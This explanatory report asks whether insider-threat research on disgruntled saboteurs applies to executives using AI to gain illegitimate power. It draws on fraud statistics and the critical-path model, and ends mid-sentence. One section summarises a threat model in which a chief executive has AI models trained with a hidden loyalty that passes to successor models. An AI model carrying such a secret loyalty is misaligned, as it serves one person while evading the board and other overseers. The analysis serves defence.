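# Do findings about disgruntled insiders apply to executives who use AI to gain power?

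## The question and the two kinds of insider

An insider threat is the danger that someone with trusted access to an organization will use it to do harm. Most of what researchers know about insider threats comes from past cases, and the best-known findings are about technical staff who turned on their employers after a grievance (the usual reference is a 2005 study by the US Secret Service and CERT, a cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon University). In those cases, something bad had usually happened to the person at work, colleagues tended to notice warning signs, and the danger peaked around the time he left. Newer research is about a different insider, the chief executive, president or general who uses AI to gain power that nobody agreed to give him. The findings about disgruntled staff may not apply to these leaders.

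Davis Lu closely fits the older picture. He was a senior software developer at Eaton Corporation, which demoted him in a corporate realignment in 2018, according to PC Gamer's *Disgruntled coder who admitted to deploying a malware kill switch*. He then began to sabotage its systems with code that caused crashes, blocked logins and deleted files. The code included a "kill switch" that would lock out every user if anyone disabled Lu's own account. He named it IsDLEnabledinAD, for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", the Microsoft service that keeps track of who may log in. On September 9, 2019, Eaton put him on leave and asked for his laptop back. Once his account was disabled, his colleagues could not log in, according to Paganini (2025), *Former developer jailed after deploying kill-switch malware at Ohio firm*. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code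 on Employer's Network Sentenced* puts the losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars. In August 2025, a court sentenced Lu to four years in prison.

A hypothetical chief executive of a leading AI company tells a small team to train the next model to put his wishes ahead of everyone else's. He also tells them to keep this out of the papers that go to the board. Nobody has demoted him and he has no grudge. The team reports to him, the company pays for the computing, and under company policy he decides how its models behave.

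This second case is invented, but it closely follows a scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research institute Forethought (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025). In that scenario, a company builds an AI system to replace senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but management overrules them, saying the limits would reduce productivity. The system will therefore obey unethical but legal instructions, such as an order to secretly make the next generation of models loyal to one person.

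### Who counts as an insider

An insider is a person who has, or had, authorized access to an organization's systems, premises or decisions. Official definitions mostly agree on this. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), counts anyone with authorized access to, or knowledge of, an organization's resources, and its examples include people entrusted with the organization's future plans. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) reviewed the literature and found that most definitions are based on access and do not include malice. By that standard, the chief executive is an insider, as Lu was, and has more access than Lu had.

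A grievance-driven insider harms the organization because he feels wronged, usually at work. CISA gives two reasons for deliberate harm, grievance and personal benefit, so an ambitious insider also fits the official definition.

The first difficulty is the word "harm", which CISA uses to mean harm to the organization. Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) uses it the same way, listing injury to employees and customers, damage to data and reputation, and disruption of the organization's mission. The executive's loyal model might do none of this. It might make the company richer and stronger while directors, shareholders and eventually voters lose out. A broad reading of "mission" could cover this case, but the chief executive has a large say in what the mission is.

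His order is an example of authorized misuse: harmful use of access or powers that the organization formally gave a person, or that he could give himself. Whether existing definitions cover it depends on small differences in wording. *Decoding Insider Threat*, from the security training company SANS, quotes a CERT centre definition that covers an insider who "intentionally exceeded or misused" his access. "Misused" can cover the executive. The definition in INSA (2015), from the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, an American industry association, refers to acts "in contravention of law or policy". An order that breaks no law and comes from the person who sets the policy seems to fall outside that definition.

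Suppose an engineer on the executive's team copies the training instructions and sends them to a journalist. CISA's list of insider behaviours includes unauthorized disclosure of information, so the engineer fits the agency's description of an insider threat better than the executive does.

### Permission and legitimacy

The solution is to ask two separate questions about any act: whether the organization permitted it, and whether it evades the limits on the person's power. An illegitimate power grab is an attempt to gain or keep power by evading the laws, elections, boards or courts meant to limit it. Lu had no permission to sabotage anything, but he was not seeking power. The executive has permission in the sense that company rules let him give the order, but he is escaping his board's control.

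The same gap appears in the Forethought report. Its leading rule is that AI systems should follow the law, but Davidson and colleagues add that some actions that could enable a coup, such as inserting secret loyalties, are not technically illegal. They say developers need to prohibit these separately. For private companies, they propose that AI should not help executives do anything that would weaken the board's or shareholders' ability to oversee them.

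The gap is wider in government, because a leader can change the law as he goes. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, Davidson distinguishes military coups from executive coups, also called self-coups, in which a leader already in office removes the limits on that office. The leader fills courts and legislatures with loyalists and passes laws that move power to himself. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was widely considered authoritarian by 2020, with no single day on which the old order ended. Davidson also thinks current law might allow a government to program military robots simply to obey the head of state. If he is right, a leader could lawfully take an important step towards a self-coup.

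Legality and company policy are therefore poor tests of legitimacy when the suspect writes the policy or can amend the law. They are easier to apply, though, than a test of purpose and concealment, because innocent acts can look much like illegitimate ones. Davidson and colleagues concede that researchers may have good reason to train a model with a hidden loyalty, such as studying how auditors could detect one. In the invented case, the instruction not to tell the board is better evidence of illegitimacy than the training itself.

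### How AI could help a leader take power

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate power grab in which AI systems do work that once needed many human supporters. Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make such a coup easier.

In cases of **singular loyalty**, institutions replace staff with AI systems that openly obey one leader, which removes people who might have refused an order. The leader need not be planning a coup when he asks for this. Obedient systems are useful to him anyway, he can invoke real authority, and it is hard to specify what a system should do when the law is unclear or two authorities disagree about it. A war or other emergency would also leave less time for scrutiny.

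**Secret loyalty.** Here the system appears to serve the institution and works for someone else. The route in the report begins inside an AI company:

- A chief executive with control over AI systems that can do AI research has them build a hidden loyalty into the next model.
- That model helps to develop its successors and passes the loyalty on.
- Eventually governments and armed forces deploy the descendants, or use them to design their own systems.

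The first step is the hardest because other models or the remaining human staff might notice. After that, the developers are disloyal too. In April 2025 the report judged that researchers could already train models to deceive users about their aims, but that the deception was basic and easy to discover. It also judged that nobody could easily give a prominent system a secret loyalty without being noticed. It predicted that both obstacles would shrink as AI took over AI research. Detection might improve too, but auditors would need good tools and access to the model's internals and training data, which a company could refuse.

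**Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the strongest capabilities in strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design for themselves, perhaps on the plea of security. The report gives a rough sense of scale. It takes an estimate that the largest AI company could perform about 10²³ operations per second by 2030, and divides by estimates of what a human brain does, which run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI did as much with each operation as a brain does, that would be

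10²³ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁶ to 10²³ / 10¹³ = 10¹⁰ copies,

or between a million and ten billion, each able to work 8,760 hours a year against about 1,800 for an American worker. The spread comes entirely from uncertainty about the brain, and the "if" carries a lot of weight. Still, even the low figure would give one person a larger staff than almost any employer has.

Exclusive access makes the other two easier to achieve. A chief executive with better AI than his auditors can hide a loyalty from them, and a president with better strategic advice can work out which loyal systems to install and where.

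Davidson and colleagues name leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely perpetrators. For secret loyalties, they rank an executive at a leading AI company above government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries. They base these judgements on who would have the opportunity, and make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. They expect that many would act only if an opportunity arose without their seeking it. They have no data on attempts, because their scenarios need AI far beyond what existed when the report came out, and the first two factors also need governments and militaries to hand important work to AI. They argue about what would become possible and do not forecast how often it would happen.

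### Four differences, tangled together

The executive differs from Lu in at least four ways that could matter for insider research.

| | Davis Lu | The chief executive | What this puts in doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motive | Anger over a demotion | Ambition, or a belief that he must take charge | That a grievance and visible distress come first |
| Authorization | Had access, but no permission for sabotage | Gives an order within his powers | Controls that look for broken rules |
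| Organizational support | Worked against the company | Has its staff, money and computers | The hope that colleagues stand in the way |
| Rank | Had superiors who could demote and suspend him | Answers only to a board | Reporting upwards, and a danger that peaks at departure |

These occur together in the two cases, but they can also occur separately. A founder who learns that his board wants him out may have a grievance as bitter as Lu's. A chief executive who falsifies accounts has rank without permission, and a clerk who looks up a neighbour's file has permission to use the database without rank. If a warning sign found among saboteurs does not appear among executives, any of the four could be the reason. Mixed cases like these are more useful for finding out which one it is than a direct comparison of the two groups, which cannot separate the four.

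### What it takes for a finding to transfer

A finding transfers from one population to another when the mechanism that produced it also works in the second. The kill switch is a good illustration. Lu's code fired because someone at Eaton could disable his account, and he wrote it because he knew that. So one plausible reason why danger rises around a departure is that the insider is about to lose access which other people control. To carry the finding over to a chief executive, one has to ask who can cut off his access, whether he would see it coming, and what he would gain by acting first. (Boards do dismiss chief executives, so the answer is not simply that nobody can.)

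Percentages from studies of disgruntled insiders are less likely to apply to executives than the mechanisms those studies describe. The share of saboteurs who gave some warning depends on which cases investigators solved and what they thought to ask, so there is no reason to expect the same number among executives, even if the same process operates. A plausible mechanism gives a reason to expect a result, but only data on senior people can confirm it. Nobody has a sample of AI-enabled coups, so the nearest evidence is about other misconduct by executives and officials, who held similar rank but often had different motives or permissions.

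One possible view is that the findings do transfer, because access and opportunity matter more than rank. Aviv Nahum, chief executive of the firm Above Security, comes closest to this view. Commenting on CISA's September 2026 revision of its guide to insider threats, he told Security Magazine that the disgruntled employee stealing files on the way out is an outdated idea of the threat, and that the common denominator is trusted access. However, he was not talking about executives, and he sells security. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* mentions leaders at any level, but as people the guide is meant to support rather than as possible threats. The revision also retains some of the older idea, since SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* describes advice on the period of raised risk around "involuntary or contentious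 departures".

No author seems to defend the opposite view, that none of the findings apply to executives because of their authority. Davidson and colleagues come near it when they warn that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. But they evidently think some older defences against insiders still work against executives. They describe insiders, "especially senior executives", as the most significant threat to an AI company's information security, and they borrow a standard defence against insiders, dividing a function among several users.

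The most reasonable starting point is to judge each finding separately, since the findings rest on different mechanisms. There is a partial precedent in CERT's work, which in 2006 began to analyse fraud, theft of confidential information and sabotage separately to look for the patterns in each. However, CERT was dividing cases by type of act, not by the insider's rank. No published study appears to test whether findings about disgruntled technical staff hold for executives who use AI to gain power, so any verdict has to rest either on data about senior people who did something else or on analogy, which is much weaker.

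## Whom the insider findings describe, and whom they leave out

The best-known percentages about insider threats come from *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), which examined 49 incidents of computer sabotage in the United States between 1996 and 2002. All the victims were in sectors that the US government treats as critical infrastructure, such as energy, water and banking. Most (63%) were information and telecommunications organizations, and another 16% were government bodies.

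The researchers found their cases by searching news and court databases and reviewing computer fraud cases that the Secret Service had investigated. They then worked backwards from the damage to the moment when the insider first had the idea. For each case they answered several hundred questions, using investigators' reports, court records and press coverage. They also interviewed people at 25 companies and 39 law enforcement or prosecutors' offices, but they interviewed only one of the insiders. Their findings about motive therefore mostly reflect what employers, investigators and courts believed about the person.

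### The 49 saboteurs

Eighty-six percent of the insiders had technical jobs. System administrators were the largest group (38%), followed by programmers (21%), engineers (14%) and IT specialists (14%). Another 10%, or about five people, held professional jobs, a category that covered editors, auditors and managers. So the sample includes a handful of managers at most, and Keeney and colleagues don't report separate figures for them. The average age was 32, and 96% were men.

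The findings on motive are striking. Eighty-five percent of the insiders held a grievance before the incident, and in 92% of those cases the grievance was about work. Multiplying the two gives

0.85 × 0.92 = 0.78,

so about 78% of all the insiders, or 38 of the 49, had a grievance about work. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of the incidents. In 92%, a specific event or series of events set the insider off, most often dismissal (47%), a dispute with a current or former employer (20%), or a demotion or transfer (13%). These numbers are slightly soft, because the researchers calculated each percentage only from the cases where they had the relevant information.

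Ambition played a larger part in one of the cases than the percentages suggest. A city government employee wanted to become finance director, but the city passed him over. The day before the new director took office, he deleted files from his own computer and a coworker's. He turned to sabotage because he didn't get the authority he wanted. If the city had promoted him and he had then misused the post, he would have had no reason to delete anything, and the researchers would probably never have heard of him.

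### What the selection rules built in

Keeney and colleagues included only insiders whose primary goal was sabotage or harm to a specific person. They left out cases in which the main motive was financial gain or the theft of information or property. Revenge unsurprisingly dominates the remaining cases, because people who damage their employer's computers and gain nothing by it are usually angry.

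The security writer Bruce Schneier made this objection in *Insider Threats* (2005), within days of the study's release. He pointed out that the study covers "attacks on information systems rather than attacks using information systems", so it misses embezzlement, which he guessed was much more common than revenge. He also complained that the researchers did not seem to acknowledge that they were looking only at attacks somebody had noticed. That is a little unfair, because they warn that their cases may not represent incidents missing from news, court and Secret Service records, and that this limits how far anyone can generalize. But they cannot correct for the problem, and Schneier is right that people notice a broken network more readily than a theft. A hidden loyalty in an AI model would be harder still to notice, since the person who put it there would want the model to keep working normally.

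There is a good way to see how much the selection rules matter, because the same project had already published a companion study with different rules. Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues (2004), in *Insider Threat Study*, looked at 23 incidents in banking and finance and did not exclude crimes committed for money. Greed was the most common reason, according to CU Times' *Greed most common reason for insider crimes in financial services* (2004). Security Magazine's *Refining Insider Threat Profiles* contrasts the two sets of findings in the same way. The differences go well beyond motive:

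| | Banking and finance (23 incidents) | Sabotage (49 incidents) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most common motive | Greed | Revenge |
| Insider had authorized access at the time | 78% | 43% |
| Insider used his or her own username and password | 43% | 30% |
| Incident took place in normal working hours | 70% | 42% |
| Incident took place at the workplace | 83% | 43%, including 8% partly by remote access |

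(The banking figures on access and passwords come from Password Research's summary of the study. Those on time and place come from CU Times.)

The typical saboteur got in from outside, often after hours, using access he was no longer supposed to have, whereas the typical bank insider was at work during the day and was allowed to use the system. Randazzo and colleagues open with two credit union employees whose normal duties included altering credit reports, and who altered some for payment. These employees were fairly junior, but in misusing authorized access they resemble the hypothetical chief executive more than Davis Lu does.

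Both samples in this comparison are small, and they differ in industry as well as type of crime, so some of the contrast may come from how banks work. Still, the 35-percentage-point gap in authorized access is wider than chance would easily produce in groups of this size. Within the same project and period, the researchers' description of insiders changed when they changed which cases they included.

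Of the two insiders from the start of the report, Lu would easily qualify under the sabotage rules, apart from the date. The chief executive who has his team build a model loyal to himself arguably meets one condition, misusing his access, but he wouldn't qualify because he isn't trying to damage the company or hurt anyone in particular. He also wouldn't appear in court or Secret Service files unless someone exposed him and a prosecutor found a law he had broken. Many such executives could therefore have been active between 1996 and 2002 without affecting the study's percentages.

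The study is also limited in what it shows about the people it does describe, because the researchers looked only at insiders who had done harm and had no comparison group of staff who hadn't. They found that 85% of saboteurs had a grievance, but not what share of people with grievances become saboteurs, which must be tiny. In *Tackling the Insider Threat*, a security research report for the ASIS Foundation, Catrantzos (2010) similarly says that research on insiders' psychology fails to explain why the vast majority of people with similar backgrounds and circumstances never betray anyone.

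Catrantzos also argues that research on insiders has drifted too far towards computer security, and so towards hackers and disgruntled staff. He worries instead about the infiltrator, who is already hostile when he applies for the job and takes it under false pretences. Catrantzos bases this partly on a Delphi study, in which a panel of experts gives its views over several rounds. He concluded that a reasonably well-prepared infiltrator is a greater threat than a disgruntled career employee, at least where the aim is to bring an institution down. This is expert judgement rather than a count of incidents. His comparison also leaves out the founder who has run a company for ten years and gradually comes to think that he should control its models, since he is neither an infiltrator nor a disgruntled career employee.

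### A larger collection with little sign of grievance

CERT went on collecting cases. Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019), a set of slides from the institute that houses CERT, covers fraud, theft of intellectual property and misuse as well as sabotage. Only 51 insiders, or 4.6%, showed signs of being disgruntled, which implies that the slides cover about 1,100 insiders in all. Thirty-four of the 51 had committed IT sabotage.

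The 85% and 4.6% figures are not directly comparable, because holding a grievance is different from showing signs of disgruntlement. A closer match for the 4.6% is the 57% of insiders in the 2005 study whom others perceived as disgruntled, which is still more than twelve times as high.

The mix of crimes is part of the explanation. If most of the insiders stole money or trade secrets, angry saboteurs will be a small share of the total. The other likely reason is that the records lack detail. The Software Engineering Institute limited these figures to publicly documented cases, mainly from federal criminal courts. A prosecutor in a fraud case has to prove what the defendant did and intended, but has little need to find out whether he resented his boss. Keeney and colleagues interviewed employers for some of their 49 cases, but CERT doesn't seem to have done so for all 1,100 insiders.

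A rough check suggests that the court records did miss some grievances. Suppose that 57% of the saboteurs in the larger collection were visibly disgruntled, as in the earlier sample. The 34 disgruntled saboteurs would then imply

34 / 0.57 ≈ 60 saboteurs in all.

That number looks low, given that CERT and the Secret Service had found 49 sabotage incidents from 1996 to 2002 alone. If most of those entered the collection and later years added many more, the true number of saboteurs is well above 60, and the records missed the disgruntlement of many of them.

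Better records probably wouldn't show that most insiders were disgruntled. For half of them to have been disgruntled, the records would have to have identified only about one disgruntled insider in eleven (4.6 / 50 ≈ 0.09). Even if they identified only one in five, the true share would be 23%. It seems fairly safe to say that most malicious insiders who end up in American criminal courts are not there because of a grievance. It's less clear that two thirds of disgruntled insiders are saboteurs, as 34 out of 51 would suggest, because prosecutors have more reason to mention anger when money doesn't explain the crime.

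This weakens the assumption that insiders are normally disgruntled, but it provides little evidence about executives. The institute does not break down its figures on disgruntlement by rank. It also left out dismissed and settled cases, and a company that discovers misconduct by its own chief executive has reason to settle.

### Fraud by senior people

The best large dataset that separates insiders by rank is about fraud. Every two years, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, asks its members about cases they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Each examiner described the largest case they had worked on between January 2024 and September 2025, and the investigation had to be complete.

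| | Employees | Managers | Owners and executives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of cases | 41% | 41% | 16% |
| Median loss | $50,000 | $125,000 | $475,000 |
| Median duration | 8 months | 14 months | 23 months |
| Organization dismissed the person | 75% | 68% | 52% |
| No internal punishment | 2% | 2% | 12% |

So these insiders are often senior, and senior insiders' frauds cost more and last longer. The median loss from a fraud by an owner or executive was more than nine times that from a fraud by an ordinary employee. The average losses were about $4.2 million for owners and executives and $890,000 for employees, a wider gap in dollars than between the medians. Multiplying the number of cases at each rank by the average loss suggests that owners and executives caused over 40% of the total losses with 16% of the cases. But a quarter of their frauds cost $96,000 or less.

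Authority itself may make an insider more damaging, since a senior person can approve larger payments and has fewer people checking him. But ACFE reports correlations, and losses also rise with the perpetrator's age, education and years at the organization. Executives probably average higher on all three, so the data can't show how much rank adds on its own.

The category also combines owners of small businesses with chief executives of multinationals, and more than a fifth of the victim organizations had fewer than 100 employees. A small firm whose owner committed the fraud may have nobody who could dismiss him, which could explain some of the difference in punishment. An AI company whose founder controls the board may have the same problem.

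A breakdown by department comes a little closer to describing executives who use AI to gain power. Corruption, which includes bribery and conflicts of interest, occurred in 66% of the 198 cases involving someone in executive or upper management, compared with 45% of all cases. Financial statement fraud occurred in 20% of these management cases, compared with 6% of all cases. Both crimes depend on powers that organizations give senior people, such as choosing suppliers and approving accounts.

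Grievance is less evident among fraud perpetrators than among the saboteurs, but it is still present. ACFE found that 45% of perpetrators had experienced trouble over their employment before or during the fraud. The most common problems were a poor performance evaluation (12%), fear of losing the job (12%) and being refused a raise or promotion (11%). Only 2% had been demoted and 7% had lost their job, whereas dismissal alone triggered 47% of the incidents in the sabotage study. The comparison is loose, partly because trouble at work can coincide with a fraud without causing it. ACFE's figures also combine all ranks, so they don't show whether executives who commit fraud have more or fewer grievances than clerks who do.

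A more basic reason for caution about motive is that both samples were limited to people with a particular motive. ACFE defines occupational fraud as using one's job for "personal enrichment" by deliberately misusing the employer's resources or assets, so everyone in its sample was after money, just as everyone in the sabotage study wanted to do damage. Neither sample can therefore be used to estimate what share of insiders act from greed, revenge or ambition. Comparing the two does show that the profile of the angry technician doesn't fit a large class of insiders, including many senior ones.

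### How many executives the count may miss

The 16% figure is a share of the frauds that somebody discovered, investigated and reported to ACFE. If executives are better at hiding their schemes, their true share is higher.

Suppose that an executive's scheme is half as likely to come to light as anyone else's. Out of 100 known cases, 16 involve executives and 84 involve other people. Each known executive case now stands for twice as many real ones, so the 16 become 32, and the executives' share is

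32 / (32 + 84) ≈ 28%.

(The share doesn't depend on what fraction of the other schemes come to light. If only half do, both numbers double.) If executives' schemes are a quarter as likely to be discovered as the others, the 16 become 64 and the share rises to 43%. Executives would commit half of all frauds only if their schemes were about a fifth as likely to be discovered.

The durations in the table suggest that "half as likely" is about the right size. This rough check assumes that every fraud has a constant chance of discovery each month, and that the median durations reflect how long discovery takes. For employees, whose frauds have a median duration of 8 months, about 65% would be discovered within a year. For owners and executives, with a median of 23 months, the figure is about 30%, a little under half the employees' rate. Over two years the figures are 88% and 51%, so the ratio is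 closer to 0.6. The gap would be narrower if the comparison included managers, whose frauds last 14 months. The durations also come only from frauds that somebody eventually caught, so they aren't direct evidence about frauds that nobody caught.

However, each examiner reported the largest case they had handled, and executives' frauds tend to be larger, so executives' share of the survey is higher than their share of all the frauds that examiners see. If this made an executive's discovered fraud twice as likely to be included, it would cancel the bias in the example above, and 16% would be about right. In-house examiners make up 59% of the respondents, and they may find it difficult to investigate the people who run their own organization, which would lower executives' share. Nobody has measured these biases, so 28% shows how sensitive the number is to them and shouldn't be quoted as an estimate.

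Collections that rely on courts probably miss more of these cases. Organizations referred only 54% of the frauds in ACFE's survey to law enforcement. Among those that didn't, 51% said that internal discipline was enough, 35% feared bad publicity and 20% had reached a private settlement. These figures aren't broken down by rank, but bad publicity is presumably a greater worry when the culprit is the chief executive. CERT's 4.6% should be treated with caution as well, because if executives settle more often and have fewer grievances than their staff, a complete count would show even less disgruntlement.

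### What fraud can and cannot stand in for

Research on executive fraud is a useful substitute when a finding depends on rank. An executive who steals and an executive who seeks power both have broad permissions, and both can influence what the board sees. If executives' frauds last longer because the people who might check them are their subordinates, a secret project to make an AI system loyal to one person could last longer for the same reason, since the mechanism doesn't depend on money. This is still an analogy, but the people in the fraud cases were executives, unlike the system administrators in the 2005 study.

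The closest match is probably financial statement fraud, in which someone intentionally misstates or leaves out important information in an organization's financial reports. The chief executive who keeps his training instructions out of the board's papers is doing something similar, but he is hiding information about a model. This kind of fraud is rare in the data, though. It occurred in 20% of the executive and upper management cases, or about 40 cases.

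Fraud data are a poor guide to how often executives would try to take power. Someone who would never steal from his company might believe that he is the right person to control its models, perhaps because he distrusts his competitors or the government. Others might steal but have no interest in power. Even a perfectly measured fraud rate for executives would therefore not set an upper or lower limit on the rate of attempted power grabs.

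The fraud data are also a weak guide to how a power grab would be discovered. Fraud is illegal and usually leaves money missing or accounts that don't add up, which gives an examiner a clear reason to investigate. An executive who orders a hidden loyalty built into an AI system may break no law and take no money. ACFE also accepts only frauds that people commit against their own employer, and this executive might be making the employer richer. Even if the figures on concealment are right for fraud, they may be too optimistic for a power grab, because nobody is looking for the equivalent of the missing money.

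Finally, these collections include only insiders who were found out. They leave out people whose fraud was never detected, and they may also leave out the most important power grabs, because a leader who completes a self-coup can gain control of the prosecutors and courts that would otherwise have produced the record.

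## Ambition instead of grievance: which warning signs remain

Security teams watch for the behaviour and circumstances that tend to come before an attack, because they can't see resentment or ambition directly. A common guide is the critical-path model, which Shaw and Sellers drew from cases of espionage, sabotage, leaking and workplace violence (*Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*). In this model, risk grows as four things accumulate, roughly in this order: personal predispositions, stressors, concerning behaviours and a poor response by the organization. Very few employees go through all four, and good management can keep someone from progressing further.

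None of the four steps strictly requires a grievance. But the explanation of how a person moves from one step to the next relies heavily on grievance, so it fits an ambitious executive poorly.

### The critical path, step by step

Predispositions are what a person brings to the job. Shaw and Sellers list psychiatric problems and addictions that affect judgment, a personality that makes it hard to accept normal constraints, a history of breaking rules, and ties to an adversary. A person can have any of these without a grievance. Band, Cappelli and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage*, describe a predisposition close to ambition, an exaggerated need for ego satisfaction or control over others, which they think can overcome a person's reluctance to break rules.

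Band and colleagues studied 30 saboteurs and nine spies. They had information about predispositions for only 60% of the saboteurs, or about 18 people. All of those saboteurs showed at least one predisposition, as did all nine spies. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because psychologists looked for broad categories such as "personality problems" in the files of saboteurs they already knew to be guilty, and had no innocent colleagues to compare them with. The researchers seem aware of the problem, since they recommend collecting data on the base rates of these risk factors.

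Shaw and Sellers make a stronger claim: "Normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts." Even if that's true, it is hard to apply to a chief executive. His board may have hired him for the same confidence, appetite for risk and impatience with rules that a security officer might consider warning signs in a system administrator.

A stressor is an event that forces a person to adjust. Shaw and Sellers include positive events, so a promotion could count as well as a demotion. But they say stressors "squeeze" a person's predispositions and produce disgruntlement, and their examples are bereavement, debt and trouble at work. They don't explain how a good event would lead to harm. In the executive's case, the most likely explanation is that success gives him an opportunity, which is a different mechanism from stress.

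Concerning behaviours are the visible part of the path. Some, such as arguments and threats to sue a supervisor, usually come from resentment. Others, such as security violations, unreported foreign travel and financial misconduct, can come from any motive. An executive who isn't angry at anyone could still do these things, but they count as violations only if a rule forbids them.

The last step is a poor response by the organization, which can mean ignoring the problem, investigating it badly or dismissing someone so abruptly that he retaliates. Ignoring the problem makes things worse whatever the motive, but retaliation depends on a grievance.

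In one of Shaw and Sellers' cases, a company dismissed its chief information officer for using his position to monitor key executives' communications. Several years later he hacked the company, and when caught he blamed the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him. The hacking fits the critical path well. The earlier spying is much closer to the subject of this report, because he was a senior person misusing the powers of his job. Shaw and Sellers report no grievance behind it.

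A later version of the model, in CREST's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, includes "crime scripts", the sequences of actions insiders take to carry out their plans. This is probably the most useful element for detecting ambitious insiders, since they also have to prepare, whatever their motives.

It isn't clear how well the model predicts who will do harm, even among ordinary staff. Shaw and Sellers say that the science is at an early stage and that its predictive ability is "not well established". In one preliminary comparison using a risk score built on the model, people known to be reliable averaged 14.8, people referred for investigation averaged 27.0, and known offenders averaged 51.7. That is encouraging, but the offenders' scores came from archived cases, in which someone has usually searched the person's past for problems, and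 this may have raised their scores.

### Why an admired executive may have a clean record

The best-known numbers on concerning behaviour come from the 2005 sabotage study. Keeney and colleagues found that 80% of the insiders had worried someone before the incident with behaviour such as lateness, unexplained absence, arguments with coworkers or poor performance. In 97% of those cases, someone at work noticed. One man who installed software emailed his employer that he would do a task he disliked "with very little effort and no attention to detail".

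However, the formal records were thinner. The behaviour had consequences for the insider in 74% of the cases where someone noticed it, so the share of all insiders who faced consequences was about

0.80 × 0.74 = 0.59.

Of the 42 cases with information, only 31% (about 13 people) had a disciplinary record. So even with fairly junior technical staff, employers seem to have reacted informally about as often as they put anything on file.

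The chief executive who has his team build a secretly loyal model would show few of these signs. Nobody logs his hours, and his performance might be excellent. The project might even improve it. If he argues with colleagues, they may just find him demanding, especially while the company is doing well. He could also do real harm without breaking a workplace rule.

It is also unclear who would record an executive's warning signs. A supervisor can put a warning in an engineer's file, and the personnel department will keep it. But the head of personnel works for the chief executive, either directly or through another manager. Only the board has the authority to discipline the chief executive, and directors may see him once a month, in a meeting he has prepared for.

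Benedict Arnold, the American general who went over to the British in 1780, is a good test of this because Shaw and Sellers use him as an example of the critical path. Arnold was senior, and his record was dreadful. The army relieved him for insubordination, he insulted members of a court martial, George Washington reprimanded him, and he wrote a petulant letter to Congress about how it had treated him. So senior people can leave warning signs. But Arnold left them because Congress and Washington had authority over him and used it. A president planning a self-coup has no commanding officer, and the courts and legislature that might reprimand him are the bodies he is trying to weaken.

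### Red flags in fraud cases

Fraud cases provide another set of warning signs, and many of the perpetrators are senior. ACFE asked its fraud examiners whether the perpetrators had shown any of 20 behavioural traits, and found that 84% had shown at least one. The most common were living beyond one's means (39%) and financial difficulties (29%). Examiners reported lateness, absence, and complaints about pay or a lack of authority in no more than 8% of cases each.

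The 84% figure is weak evidence that red flags work. Examiners answered the question after they knew who was guilty, and ACFE has no figures for honest staff. With 20 traits on the list, many honest people would show one as well. If each trait were present in 5% of honest employees, and the traits were independent of each other, the share with at least one would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The 5% is a guess, and it's probably too low for some items, such as divorce or family problems, but traits overlap, which would reduce the total. Still, the 84% could make the gap between guilty and innocent people look far larger than it is.

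Warning signs about money are also the wrong ones for someone who wants power, since a wealthy founder can live lavishly within his means. The signs closest to ambition are unwillingness to share duties (12%), bullying or intimidation (11%) and a "wheeler-dealer" attitude (9%). These three and a refusal to take holidays were associated with the longest frauds in the survey, with median durations of 18 to 24 months, compared with 12 months for all cases and 23 months for those by owners and executives.

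One explanation is that executives show these traits more often. Another is that people who bully their colleagues and keep work to themselves are harder to catch at any rank. ACFE doesn't break its red flags down by rank, so there's no way to tell which is right. It collects both red flags and rank for each case, so it could presumably publish the breakdown without a new survey. That would be the most useful table for this question.

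For now, differences between types of fraud give a small hint about which warning signs remain. In financial statement fraud, which is more common among senior managers, 16% of perpetrators had faced excessive internal pressure to perform, compared with 5% of all perpetrators. In corruption cases, 29% had an unusually close relationship with a supplier or customer, compared with 17% overall. These signs concern a person's situation and relationships, and someone can show them without being unhappy or unreliable.

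Disciplinary history is also a poor guide to who is committing fraud. ACFE found that 85% of perpetrators had no known punishment for fraud-related conduct before the scheme, and 88% had never been charged with fraud. These figures cover only earlier fraud, so they aren't comparable with the 31% in the sabotage study, which covers discipline of any sort.

### Ambitious leaders in the theft cases

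The best direct evidence on ambition comes from thefts of trade secrets and other intellectual property. In *Insider Theft of Intellectual Property for Business Advantage*, Moore, Cappelli and colleagues (2009) analysed 35 American cases in which insiders took confidential information to a new job, a new business or a foreign organization. They found two patterns that were about equally common. In one, an "entitled independent" acts alone and takes work he feels is his. In the other, an "ambitious leader" recruits insiders to steal for some larger purpose.

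Dissatisfaction played a role in 39% of the entitled independent cases but only 6% of the ambitious leader cases. The percentages imply about seven of 18 cases and one of 17. These numbers are tiny, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if ambition can replace grievance as a motive. None of the insiders who stole for a foreign government or company showed any dissatisfaction.

In one case, the head of the public finance department at a securities firm organized his staff to collect documents for a competitor. Over one weekend he sent in resignation letters for himself and everyone he had recruited, and they all started work at the competitor the following week. He used his own team, much as the hypothetical chief executive does. He probably would not have appeared on a list of angry or failing employees.

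Moore and colleagues think that entitlement was common in both groups. They infer it mainly from what people stole, which was usually information from their own area of work, and they admit that entitlement is hard to measure without interviews. They also mention a man who seems to have felt more entitled after his employer told him that he had saved the company "millions of dollars". If praise can have this effect, a very successful executive might become riskier because of achievements that everyone around him welcomes.

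Although these insiders didn't complain, they gave off other signs:

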